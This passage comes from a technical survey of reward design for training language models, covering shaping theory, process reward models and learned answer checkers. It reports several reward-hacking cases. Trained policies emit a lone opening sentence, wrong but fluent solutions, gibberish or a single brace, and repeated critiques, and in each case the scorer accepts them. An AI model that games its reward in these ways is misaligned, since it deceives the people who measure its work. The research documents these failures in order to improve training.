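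ADOPS keeps separate estimates of the original return and the bonus return. When an action is worse than the current policy under the original reward, ADOPS lowers its bonus just enough to keep it worse overall. When the action is at least as good, ADOPS raises the bonus if the action would otherwise be worse overall. The proof assumes that training settles only on stable policies. Roughly, a policy is unstable if changing one action in one state gives an alternative that is better under any mixture of the two.

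The 2026 version for language models is simpler, because training can compare finished solutions directly. Let $U$ be the PRM reward that a solution collects from the current step to its end. Let $U^*$ be the most that any correct solution collects from the same point, or zero if that is negative. The correction to the step's reward is

$$F_2 = \begin{cases}\min(0,\ 1 + U^* - U - \epsilon) & \text{if the answer is wrong}\\ \max(0,\ U^* - U) & \text{if the answer is right}\end{cases}$$

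where ε is a tiny positive number. Suppose each solution is a single long step, and the PRM gives 2 to a correct solution and 6 to an impressive wrong one. With 1 for a correct answer, the raw totals are 3 and 6. ADOPS cuts the wrong solution to just under 3.

The correct solution now scores highest, but only by ε. This matters when a policy can't yet solve the problem reliably. Suppose an honest policy is right 60% of the time and otherwise writes plain wrong solutions that get 1 from the PRM. Its average reward is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2. A policy that always writes the impressive wrong solution gets almost 3. The theorem still holds, since a policy that is always right would get slightly more, but training may never reach that policy. With the mean subtracted, the honest policy averages 0.6 and the policy that writes the impressive wrong solution averages 0.

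### The VersaPRM test

Forbes and colleagues used VersaPRM's training data to see how often a PRM's scores change which solution ranks first. The dataset contains about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject benchmark. It labels each step 1 (good) or −1 (poor) and records whether each solution's answer was right.

For each question, they added the step rewards to the reward for the answer and found the solution with the highest total. A correct solution that scored below that total counted as a false negative, and an incorrect solution that reached it counted as a false positive. The table gives percentages of all solutions.

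| Reward | Right, top total | Right, below top (false negative) | Wrong, top total (false positive) | Wrong, below top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw PRM labels | 7.4 | 44.8 | 3.2 | 44.6 |
| Delta | 51.6 | 0.6 | 13.5 | 34.2 |
| Mean subtracted | 52.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.8 |
| ADOPS | 52.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.8 |

The raw labels misplace 48% of the solutions and Delta about 14%. Most of the raw labels' errors are right solutions without a top total, which make up 44.8% of all solutions. That figure exaggerates the danger because it includes right solutions beaten by other right solutions, perhaps ones with more good steps, and a preference between two right answers doesn't lower accuracy. The wrong solutions with a top total are more worrying, because under the raw labels they are only 3.2% of all solutions but 30% of those with a top total.

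Delta has more false positives because far more solutions tie for the top total. Its step rewards add up to the first step's label, so only a few totals are possible. Of the solutions with a top total, 21% are false positives, a lower share than with the raw labels. Some of these false positives probably come from questions that no solution answered correctly, where a good first step is enough for a positive total.

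Forbes and colleagues recalculated the rewards of existing solutions in a fixed dataset and trained no policy on them. The zeros for the two new methods follow from the algebra, because once the step rewards add up to zero, the total is just the answer check and always agrees with it. The test is therefore good evidence that raw step labels create a bad incentive, but it provides no evidence that either new method makes a model better at solving problems.

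### Rewarding progress towards the answer

The theorem leaves the choice of potential open. According to Klassen's lecture, the ideal potential for each state would be the best return achievable from it, because the agent would then have almost nothing left to learn. When the only reward is 1 for a correct answer, a natural approximation is the probability that the current text will lead to a correct answer, and changes in that probability measure progress.

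Amrith Setlur and colleagues developed this idea in *Rewarding Progress* (2024). Their process advantage verifiers predict how much a step changes the chance that a separate model, the prover, will finish the solution correctly. If the prover would succeed 90% of the time before the line "60 − 17 = 53" and 20% of the time after it, the line gets a reward of −0.7. A correct line that leaves the chance at 90% gets zero, so restating known facts adds no reward. The prover must be neither too strong nor too weak. A very strong one recovers from almost any mistake and a very weak one fails wherever it starts, so in both cases no step changes its chance of success much.

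If the estimated chances were exact, these rewards would be safe. They would add up to the final chance, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the starting chance, which is the same for every solution to the problem. Progress rewards would therefore only add weight to the original reward. With a learned predictor, however, the final chance is the predictor's estimate for the finished solution, so a policy can still gain reward by making a wrong solution look finished and correct.

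Conditional reward modelling, whose step reward of $\log(1-h)$ appeared earlier as a remedy for padding, has the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues derive that reward from the theorem. Their potential is the logarithm of the estimated probability that no step so far has gone wrong, and each new step changes this potential by $\log(1-h)$. But they don't set the potential to zero at the end, so the total reward still includes the model's estimate that the solution is right.

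Suppose the model gives a wrong solution a 90% chance of being right and a correct one a 20% chance. The wrong solution's step rewards total −0.11, and the correct one's total −1.61. Even if a correct answer adds 1, the correct solution totals −0.61, so the wrong one still scores higher. The paper cites the theorem's guarantee, but the theorem doesn't cover this reward.

The reward still worked well in practice, and not only on the MATH problems mentioned earlier. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks, calculated from Zhang and colleagues' results.

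| Training reward | Average of all six | Average of the three larger benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9 | 46.8 |
| Verified answers | 43.7 | 50.9 |
| Conditional step rewards | 48.5 | 52.4 |
| Conditional step rewards and verified answers | 49.7 | 55.2 |

The second column is more reliable because the other three benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems each. On the larger benchmarks, conditional step rewards alone did slightly better than verified answers, and combining the two did better than either. A reward can evidently be useful even if it isn't proven to leave the best policy unchanged. Without that guarantee, its success depends on how well the scorer judges the solutions that training produces, which the theorem does not address.

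### What the guarantee leaves out

Two rewards can share the same best policy and still produce very different agents in training. Forbes and colleagues showed this in 2024 with DoorKey, a small grid world where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The agent also received a bonus for visiting less familiar positions. In one setting, an agent trained with the uncorrected bonus took about 60 steps on average, because it could collect more bonuses by taking longer. Subtracting each bonus from the reward ten steps later reduced this to about 37. But when all the bonuses were subtracted at the last step, the agent never learned to reach the goal reliably and averaged 636 steps, about the same as with no bonus. Centering the bonuses first, by subtracting their average, fixed that failure, and the agent then took about 52 steps.

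The results were worse in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which points are so rare that agents need an exploration bonus to find any. In the 2025 experiments, all the earlier safe methods scored lower than the uncorrected bonus. Subtracting the bonus at the last step never earned a point, because the amount subtracted has to grow to make up for discounting. At a discount factor of 0.99, offsetting a bonus of 1 after 1,000 steps means subtracting about 23,000. Language-model training usually avoids this problem by not discounting. Another method faded the bonus out by the halfway point of training, and its score dropped as the bonus disappeared and never recovered. The basic form of ADOPS did better than these methods, and a version that phased in the correction also beat the uncorrected bonus, with 20 runs of each.

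A potential can also slow learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several standard algorithms, shaping with a potential produces the same updates as using that potential to set the learner's initial estimates. A misleading potential is therefore equivalent to bad initial estimates, which the learner has to correct before it makes progress. Neural networks add further complications. Bahrpeyma describes experiments by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to every potential changed how well shaping worked, although it makes no difference in the idealised theory.

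The guarantee also preserves any faults in the original reward. An answer check accepts both the face-mask solution with "2 days in a day" and a sound one, so both are optimal under it. Any method that leaves the set of best policies unchanged must keep both optimal. Mean subtraction gives the two solutions the same total, and ADOPS raises the PRM reward of every solution with a correct answer to match the highest. Designers who add a PRM to encourage sound reasoning therefore need a reward that changes which policy is best, and they have to accept that the PRM's mistakes will also affect which one that is.

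All of this assumes there is an original reward worth protecting. Mathematics problems with known answers and programs with good tests have one. If a PRM supplies the only reward, as in the PURE runs without verified answers, the original reward is zero for every solution, so every policy is equally good under it and preserving the set of best policies rules nothing out. A designer could instead use a learned score for the finished text as the original reward, but the guarantee would then preserve any errors in that score.

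## What process reward models mistake for good reasoning

The fixes described so far change how training combines step scores. They don't help if the PRM gives high scores to bad text, which may happen during training even if the PRM judges ordinary solutions well.

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested two families of open PRMs for this weakness. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B to find the first wrong step, so the researchers used its lowest step score as the reward for a solution. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, which has 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions, estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, so they used its last step score.

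### Edits that should and shouldn't change the score

In the first test, which involved no training, the researchers compared each PRM's scores for solutions before and after GPT-4o edited them. The solutions came from ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first error in a solution. Four kinds of edit kept the meaning and should have left the score unchanged. The other four broke the reasoning or its link to the question and should have lowered the score sharply. The table gives the mean changes for the two 7-billion-parameter PRMs, whose scores run from 0 to 1.

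| Edit | Should the score fall? | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | No | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution made wordier | No | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Solution made more concise | No | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Text reordered within a step | No | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Numbers in the question altered | Yes | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added | Yes | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Unrelated question substituted | Yes | −0.32 | −0.20 |
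| Question removed | Yes | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The Qwen PRM usually detects when the numbers in a question have been changed but the solution hasn't. In one example, Jeff's workplace moves from 3 miles away to 8, but the solution still has him walking 3 miles each way. The Skywork PRM's score falls about half as far as Qwen's after such changes. Adding an invented assumption to a solution, such as that two numbers are both greater than 20, lowers its Skywork score by only 0.15.

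Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluent writing and don't verify reasoning. That fits Skywork's weak response to invented assumptions, but it understates what the Qwen PRM can detect, since that model responded strongly to two of the four harmful edits. The Qwen PRM's average does obscure how uneven its scores were, because many solutions with an invented assumption lost nearly their whole score while many others lost almost nothing.

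The results for unrelated questions are less reliable. According to the paper's discussion, Skywork's scores typically fall by about 0.8 and Qwen's barely change, which is hard to reconcile with the means in the table. The results for removed questions are clearer and suggest that most of the score comes from the solution's text alone. This may partly explain why a policy can earn reward by solving some other problem.

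### Training with the PRM as the only reward

The researchers then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, on the 2024 AIME problems. The only reward came from either the smaller Skywork PRM or the Qwen PRM.

With Skywork, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never rose above 3 to 4%. The policy had learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy now gave the same reply to every problem, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

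These runs show that a PRM's score can become almost useless as a measure of correctness. They are weaker evidence that training on a PRM damages a capable model, because this policy could solve almost none of the problems before training. There was also no comparison run with verified answers, which might not have improved such a weak policy much either.

### How much of the gain was style

The rise in Skywork's scores could have come from better arguments that still ended in wrong answers, or from wording that the PRM overrates. To tell which, the researchers reworded the trained policy's solutions to the 2025 AIME problems without changing the mathematics, and scored them again.

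| Solutions | Mean Skywork score |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| Policy after training, solutions reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.641 − 0.246 = 0.395, and rewording took away 0.641 − 0.472 = 0.169 of that. The share of the gain that depended on wording is therefore

$$\frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%.$$

This result is striking because rewording ordinary solutions had lowered the larger Skywork PRM's score by only 0.02. The smaller version may be more sensitive to style in general. But a PRM can also score ordinary styles about the same and still overrate a style that is rare in ordinary solutions. Training against the PRM would lead a model to adopt that style, even though a test on ordinary solutions would not reveal the problem.

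Tiwari and colleagues attribute the other 57% to content. Accuracy stayed close to zero, so this share isn't evidence of better reasoning. It could come from convincingly structured arguments or from stylistic features that survived the rewording. The 43% is approximate because the comparison didn't include reworded solutions from the untrained policy. If rewording alone lowers this PRM's scores, the true share is below 43%.

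### Why the more resistant PRM failed faster

The researchers also ran an automated search for added text that would raise the scores of faulty solutions. The search worked very well on the smaller Skywork PRM, slightly on the larger one and not at all on the Qwen PRM. Yet only the Qwen PRM's reward reached its maximum almost immediately in training.

This is probably because the search could only add text. The Qwen PRM's reward was the lowest step score, which added text can't raise unless it changes how the PRM scores the faulty step. A policy can also leave out the faulty step and, as in PURE, stop after one harmless sentence.

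This exploit is also easy to find. Many solutions already begin with such a sentence, so the policy only has to learn to stop after it. On problems this hard, nearly every full attempt contains a mistake and gets a low minimum score. A reply that stops early will then score higher than the others in its group, and GRPO will give it a large advantage.

The same opening would probably score badly with Skywork, which estimates the chance of success. A weak policy that has just begun an AIME problem is unlikely to solve it, so to score well it has to write something that looks close to a correct answer. The two failures therefore match the two quantities that step scores can measure, since making no claims is the safest way to score well on correctness and looking nearly finished is the best way to score well on the chance of success.

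### Labels that credit wrong steps

Some of these errors come from the training labels. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba studied this problem while building the Qwen PRM used above (*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, 2025). They first labelled steps by sampling continuations, as *Math-Shepherd* does, and found that the resulting PRM was poor at locating errors.

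Sampling can mislabel a step in both directions. A hard label needs only one successful continuation out of $K$, so if each succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$P(\text{label} = 1) = 1-(1-p)^K.$$

Suppose a step is wrong, but the completer recovers from the error 30% of the time. With eight continuations, the step has a 94% chance of being labelled correct. If a step is right but the problem is so hard that only 5% of continuations succeed, eight continuations give it a 66% chance of being labelled wrong. Sampling more continuations makes right steps less likely to be mislabelled, but wrong steps more likely. With 32 continuations, a wrong step has a 97% chance of being labelled correct even if the completer recovers only 10% of the time.

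When Zhang and colleagues required more of the eight continuations to succeed before labeling a step correct, their PRMs got worse, probably because the stricter rule rejects more correct steps from which the problem is still hard to solve.

They then compared three sources of labels. The error-finding score in the table is an F1 score, which is high only if the PRM both locates errors and accepts error-free solutions. The last column gives accuracy when the PRM picks one of eight solutions.

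| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Error-finding score | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Training on human labels gave by far the best error-finding score with less than a third of the data, but the worst score for selecting answers. The differences in the last column are small, and none of the three beat taking the most common answer, which scored 66.2%. A plausible cause of the reversal is that best-of-8 accuracy counts only final answers, so a PRM gets no credit for rejecting a solution that reaches the right answer through a faulty step. Its score may even fall if the solution it picks instead has a wrong answer.

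ProcessBench contains 521 solutions of this kind, which have a right answer but a faulty step. When the results that Zhang and colleagues report are pooled, the original Math-Shepherd PRM located the faulty step in 14% of these solutions, Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM in 17%, and a PRM trained on human labels in 33%. Training a model with such PRMs would do little to discourage solutions like the one with "2 days in a day".

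Some PRMs seem to score the answer more than the reasoning. For four of the PRMs that the Alibaba team examined, including Math-Shepherd's and Skywork's, the lowest step score fell on the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of the selected solutions. When the lowest score determines the reward, such a PRM often works much like an outcome reward model.

In response, the team kept only the training examples where sampled continuations and a language-model judge agreed on the location of the first error, which left about 40% of the data. The released 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on data filtered this way, had an error-finding score of 73.5 and located 56% of the faulty steps in solutions with right answers. A 72-billion-parameter version scored 78.3 and located 66%. These are large improvements, but the smaller PRM still gave full reward to a single opening sentence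 in the training runs by Tiwari and colleagues, so better labels for genuine attempts were evidently not enough to make it score non-attempts correctly.

### Replies missing from the training data

PRMs are trained on attempts to solve problems. An opening that restates the question or announces a method is almost always free of error, so it is labeled "correct", and a solution nearly always follows it. A PRM therefore cannot learn from this data that an opening alone is worthless.

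As with PURE's empty replies, the PRM scores an opening without access to what follows. Unless something marks the end of the reply, the opening gets the same score whether or not a solution comes next, so more examples of good and bad openings wouldn't fully solve the problem.

The choice of labels still affects which exploit appears. Gadetsky and colleagues trained two 14-billion-parameter PRMs on the same PRM800K solutions, one using the human labels and the other using only the probabilities a language model gave to the marks "correct" and "incorrect" after each step. The two were about equally good at choosing the best of eight answers, with average accuracies of 60.0% and 60.1%.

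With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, training on the PRM built from human labels led by about step 30 to the almost empty replies described earlier. With the other PRM, the policy began at about training step 100 to stop after the first step of its solution. Asked to solve |2*n* − 7| = 3, for example, it split the equation into its two cases and went no further. The PRM scored such openings between 0.94 and 0.99. Training the two mathematics-specialised policies on this PRM finished without visible hacking.

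To find the cause, the researchers trained another PRM with the ordinary supervised method, but on labels produced by the second PRM. The policy no longer gave almost empty replies and instead wrote its full solution as one long step. This PRM differed from the first only in its labels, so the kind of exploit seems to depend more on the pattern of labels than on the training method. The experiment used one policy model and doesn't identify which feature of the labels made the difference.

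### Scorers that read the whole reply

Cheng and colleagues suggested that generative PRMs, which write an assessment before giving a score, might avoid the problem of empty replies. Ghimire, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tried one as the only reward. Their PRM read the complete reply, judged each paragraph, and then judged the reply as a whole. If $m$ is the lowest paragraph score and $c$ is the score for the complete reply, the reward is the harmonic mean

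$$r = \frac{2mc}{m+c}.$$

Suppose a reply that stops after one harmless opening sentence scores 0.95 as a paragraph but only 0.05 as a complete reply. Its reward is 0.095, so stopping that early no longer gets a high reward.

In a 300-step run on MATH problems, reply length stayed stable, but the PRM's reward kept rising after measured accuracy suddenly dropped. Accuracy dropped partly because the policy had stopped putting its final answer in a box, and the accuracy check counted any unboxed answer as wrong. The drop therefore exaggerates the loss of mathematical ability. The reward still didn't match the task, since the instructions asked for a box and the PRM didn't enforce it.

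Reading the whole reply also didn't protect the generative PRM in *ScalePRM* (2025) from the appended problems described earlier.

### The same weakness in answer checkers

Similar exploits work against scorers that are given the correct answer. Simple rules for comparing answers can reject correct ones written in an unexpected form, so developers sometimes use a language model to make the comparison. Comparing answers is a much narrower task than judging a chain of reasoning, but the checker is still a learned model.

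In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report finding the problem when one of their training runs collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received the question, the correct answer and the policy's reply. The replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", and the judge accepted them. The second example is almost the same sentence that the Qwen PRM rewarded. But this judge had the whole reply, in which nothing followed the opening, so scoring a step without its continuation can't be the only cause of such errors.

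They then gave ten empty or generic replies to a range of judges. On questions from many subjects, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step" as correct 70.5% of the time. GPT-4o accepted it 23.8% of the time, Claude 4 Sonnet 4.1% and OpenAI's o1 2.2%. Larger models weren't always harder to fool, since the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 accepted the same sentence only 15.4% of the time. These models are old, so the rates are a poor guide to current judges.

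Adding examples of worthless replies to the training data largely removed the weakness. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 generated solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled them all as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. Judges trained on this mixture accepted almost none of the ten test replies, which were not in the training data. This supports the view that judges accept worthless replies partly because their training data contains too few of them. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) applies a related idea to PRMs by training a second model to write wrong steps that the PRM accepts. This approach is covered later with other defences.

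Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that greater accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't make a checker safer. They tested rule-based checkers on mathematics datasets. Answers the rules accepted were almost always correct, but the rules rejected about 14% of correct answers. The researchers therefore had a language model recheck the rejected answers. With an unmodified 1.5-billion-parameter model doing this, the policy's average benchmark score was 57.3%, compared with 55.0% for the rules alone.

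They then fine-tuned this small model to check answers better. Among answers the rules had rejected, it now recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and the answers it accepted were correct more often. But after about 450 training steps, its rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's ratings of the same answers fell. The policy had learned to output a single character, such as an opening brace, or a long stretch of gibberish, which the checker accepted. The best average score from this run was 55.6%, hardly better than with the rules alone.

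| Second checker after the rules | Correct answers recognised (%) | Meaningless symbols accepted (%) | Hacked in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, unmodified | 49 | 23.6 | No |
| Same model, fine-tuned | 62 | 29.5 | Yes |
| xVerify-3B, direct yes or no | 78 | 0.2 | No |

The unmodified model accepted meaningless symbols nearly as often as the fine-tuned one, yet the policy didn't exploit this. Huang and colleagues suspect their policy was too weak to find the exploit. If so, a training run without reward hacking shows only that this policy didn't find a weakness in the time it had, and a stronger policy might find one.

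The most robust checker in the table, xVerify, outputs its verdict without writing out any reasoning. The researchers think written reasoning gives misleading text more chances to influence the verdict. This doesn't necessarily contradict the suggestion that generative PRMs would be safer, because an answer checker only has to compare an answer with the correct one it is given, while a PRM has to work out whether a step is valid. Writing out its reasoning may help a PRM do that. Whether a PRM writes an assessment is also separate from its inability to see later steps.

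A judge's measured weakness also depends on how researchers use it. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted about half of the meaningless replies in tests by Zhao and colleagues, but only 0.4% of meaningless symbols in tests by Huang and colleagues, which used different questions and prompts. Zhao and colleagues found that leaving the question out of the judge's prompt made these errors much rarer, so the prompt could account for much of the gap.

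### Newer and larger models

More recent tests have found different weaknesses in different PRMs. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) edited 4,687 solutions without changing their final answers and scored them with five PRMs. Adding redundant steps raised the Qwen PRM's score by more than a tenth in 47.6% of cases. Math-Shepherd's PRM was more sensitive to step order. Reordering independent steps lowered the correlation between its scores and correct answers from 0.38 to about 0.23.

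The inflation threshold is relative, so a bad solution whose score rises from 0.02 to 0.03 counts as inflated. Human checkers found that reordering had damaged the answer or the reasoning in 11.3% of the sample they examined, although the researchers removed the identified cases. No policy was trained on these PRMs, so we can't tell from this test which weaknesses a policy would learn to exploit.

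The evidence from training is even narrower. The policies in the PRM experiments above had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and Tiwari and colleagues used only 30 training problems. All the PRMs were open models with at most 14 billion parameters. Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter PRM is better at finding errors, but its published tests cover only error-finding and selection.

A stronger policy could make the problem better or worse. If it writes mostly correct steps, its genuine solutions also score well, and an empty opening has less of an advantage. But it may also find exploits sooner, and the one available comparison suggests that it does. When Gadetsky and colleagues trained mathematics-specialised policies on the PRM with human labels, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy collapsed after several hundred training steps, and the 7-billion-parameter policy collapsed after fewer than 50.

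## Rewards built from several terms: format, length, behaviour and rubrics

Step scores are one of several kinds of term that designers add to a reward for correct answers. The survey by Yang and colleagues also lists terms for length, format, style and readability, and notes that designers usually combine competing goals in a sum with fixed weights. Other terms reward varied solutions, good use of a search tool, or meeting a list of written criteria. Many of these terms are much easier to earn than the reward for a correct answer. If a program checks a term exactly, as it can with format, a policy can earn that term on wrong answers without fooling any scorer.

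### Format, length and signs of checking

A format term usually rewards a policy for putting its reasoning and answer inside the required tags. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) compared two ways of applying this term while training a medical search agent. In one run, every reply could earn the format score, which rose steadily while correctness fluctuated with no clear trend. In the other run, only correct answers could earn it, and both scores rose.

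The format score was only a small part of the total reward, but a small weight gives little protection under GRPO. Like the share of correct steps discussed earlier, the format score alone determines the update whenever every answer in a group is wrong, whatever its weight.

Length terms can also distort training on hard problems. If every extra token lowers the reward and all eight solutions to a problem are wrong, the shortest gets the highest advantage. This trains the policy to stop early on problems that may need longer reasoning. Designers can reduce this effect by penalizing only very long replies. The survey describes DAPO, which applies a penalty that grows once a reply passes a threshold, and ThinkPrune, which gives no reward to replies over a limit and lowers that limit in rounds.

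A program can award bonuses for reflection or checking by counting phrases such as "let me check this", but the count doesn't show whether the policy checked anything. The survey warns that policies can learn to insert transition words and logical markers without doing the reasoning that normally accompanies them.

### A search agent rewarded for good behaviour

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, subtitled *What Broke & Why*, describes a run in which such terms displaced correctness. The policy was a 4-billion-parameter model that answered factual questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Accuracy alone couldn't distinguish an agent that used its search results from one that guessed from memory, so Verma added four behavioural terms:

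$$R = F_1 + w_g G - w_c C - w_r D - w_a A$$

$F_1$ measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1. $G$ (grounding) measures how well the retrieved passages support the agent's answer. The other terms penalise the number of tool calls ($C$), repeated queries ($D$) and malformed tool calls ($A$). The weights $w$ set how much each term counts.

| Training step | Training score | Exact-match accuracy on held-out questions | Other signs |
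|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | About 26.8% | Grounding improving |
| 1,000 | About 0.50 | About 19.9% | Grounding about 88%, one query per question |
| 1,302 | Collapsed | Bad | Replies far too long and cut off |
| 1,416 | Collapsed again | Bad | Length limit already doubled |

Verma's figures show that accuracy had already fallen by step 1,000, although he places the split between reward and accuracy at step 1,302, when training itself broke down. At step 1,000 the agent made only about one query per question, although he describes it as searching a lot to look diligent. The penalties encourage the agent to search less, since it can earn most of the behavioural reward by searching once and copying an answer from whatever it finds, even if it has found the wrong passage.

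The size of the early drop is uncertain, though the later collapse is clearer. Verma's first evaluations used only about 36 questions per dataset. If these averages come from six such sets, the 6.9-point drop is less than twice its standard error.

Verma argues that changing the weights would only replace one exploit with another, because some mixture of behavioural points would still be available without a correct answer. This is partly right. The bound given earlier shows that small bonuses can reduce the best policy's accuracy only slightly, so the weights limit the damage at the optimum. But they protect much less during training with GRPO, as the format example shows. Verma's evidence is also indirect. Doubling the length limit didn't prevent a second collapse, which counts against one other explanation but doesn't test different weights.

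### Paying for behaviour only when the answer is right

His solution was gating, which multiplies the behavioural terms by a measure of correctness instead of simply adding them:

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,\big(w_g G - w_c C - w_r D - w_a A\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The multiplier $F_1\,\sigma(F_1)$ is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for an $F_1$ of 0.5 and 0.73 for a fully correct answer. The table compares the two rewards when good behaviour is worth 0.6.

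| Reply | $F_1$ | Behaviour total | Added | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, well behaved | 0 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Half right, no behaviour points | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Half right, well behaved | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| Right, no behaviour points | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Right, well behaved | 1 | 0.6 | 1.60 | 1.44 |

When the terms are summed, a well-behaved wrong answer scores higher than a half-right one, and a well-behaved half-right answer scores higher than a fully correct one. Using gating instead of a sum reverses both rankings.

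A simpler gate would multiply the behavioural terms by 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Verma prefers the smooth version partly because it gives some behavioural guidance on answers that are nearly right, which is a sound reason. His other reason is that it keeps the reward differentiable, but this does not matter in GRPO, which uses only the reward's value to compute advantages and never differentiates the reward.

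The gate also removes the penalties from wrong answers, so a completely wrong answer scores 0 even after twenty repeated searches. With a behaviour total of −1.5, a fully correct answer scores about −0.10, which is less than the 0 for a wrong one, so the designer has to limit the penalties even with a gate.

Verma then changed the reward's structure in separate runs. Without the gate, training did not collapse but gave worse results. With $F_1$ as the only term, training collapsed and the agent made far too many tool calls. A gate with a constant weight gave the worst results. These runs suggest that gating helps, but that an additive reward does not always cause collapse.

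Verma's results show less about how much gating helps. On six benchmarks, the gated agent averaged 28.2%, compared with 33.9% for a published agent with 3 billion parameters. Two evaluations of Verma's best version, each with 500 questions per dataset, averaged 30.8% and 23.1%, and he hasn't resolved the difference. *QuarkMedSearch* provides better evidence for gating itself because it directly compared the added and gated versions of the same term.

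### What a gate gives up

A gated bonus gives the policy no guidance on problems it never solves, which are the hard ones where it most needs help. Verma recommends first training the policy to imitate good solutions, giving partial credit, or starting with easier problems.

Gating also increases the effect that errors in the correctness check have on the reward. Suppose correctness is worth 1 and good behaviour 0.5. When the terms are added, fooling the check raises the reward for a well-behaved wrong answer from 0.5 to 1.5, a gain of 1. With a simple 0-or-1 gate, the reward rises from 0 to 1.5. A well-behaved correct answer that the check wrongly rejects loses 1.5 instead of 1. Word overlap is a particularly weak check. If the correct answer is "Paris", the reply "not Paris" has an $F_1$ of 0.67, so it earns most of the correctness reward and partly opens Verma's gate.

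A less obvious problem is that a gate protects the ranking of individual replies but not the policy's overall accuracy. With a 0-or-1 gate, a policy's average reward is

$$\text{accuracy} \times (1 + \text{average bonus on correct answers}).$$

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and can earn a bonus of 1. A policy that is right 75% of the time and earns the bonus on half its correct answers averages 1.125. A policy that is right only 60% of the time but always earns the bonus on correct answers averages 1.2. If the bonus is 0.1, the more accurate policy scores higher, 0.79 to 0.66. In general, if bonuses can add at most $B$ to a correct answer's reward, the policy with the higher average reward must be more than $1/(1+B)$ times as accurate as the other. With a bonus of 1, this guarantees only that it is more than half as accurate.

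### The critic that repeated itself

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, saw a gated reward fail in practice. They trained a model to read two responses, write critiques of them and choose the better one. With only two options, a model can often guess correctly. Even when Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly, its critiques were flawed 26% of the time. The researchers therefore added a process reward for critiques that matched those written by humans:

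$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the choice is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda P & \text{if the choice is right} \end{cases}$$

$P$ is 1 if the similarity to the human critiques is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The weight λ is between 0 and 1.

The process reward first measured similarity by recall, the share of the human points that the model also made. The model learned to write too many critiques, and its benchmark results got worse. The reward was then changed to an F1 score, which also counts precision, the share of the model's points that match human ones. Late in long training runs, the model began repeating identical critiques. Its replies became very long and the process reward rose, while the reward for correct choices fell.

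Repeating a point could raise the reward without adding a new idea. Suppose the human made two points and the model made two, one of which matches. Precision and recall are both 0.5, so the F1 score is 0.5, which earns no process reward. If the model writes the matching point four times and the scorer counts each copy, precision rises to 0.8 and the F1 score to 0.62, which earns the full process reward.

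The gate couldn't prevent this because repetition raised the bonus on correct choices. The researchers changed the scoring model's instructions so that it first checked for repeated arguments. Since a language model makes this check, it may also catch reworded repetition, which PURE's detector of identical text missed.

### Clipped, conditional and bounded bonuses

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, used a gate together with two other limits. Their method, DIVER, gives a bonus to solutions that differ from the others in their group. One version measures differences in wording, and another measures the share of a solution's formulas that appear in no other solution. With $d$ for this diversity score, the reward is

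$$r' = r + \lambda \cdot \text{clip}(d, 0, u) \cdot \mathbb{I}[\text{answer correct}].$$

Clipping caps the diversity score at $u$, and the weight λ shrinks during training. The last factor is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

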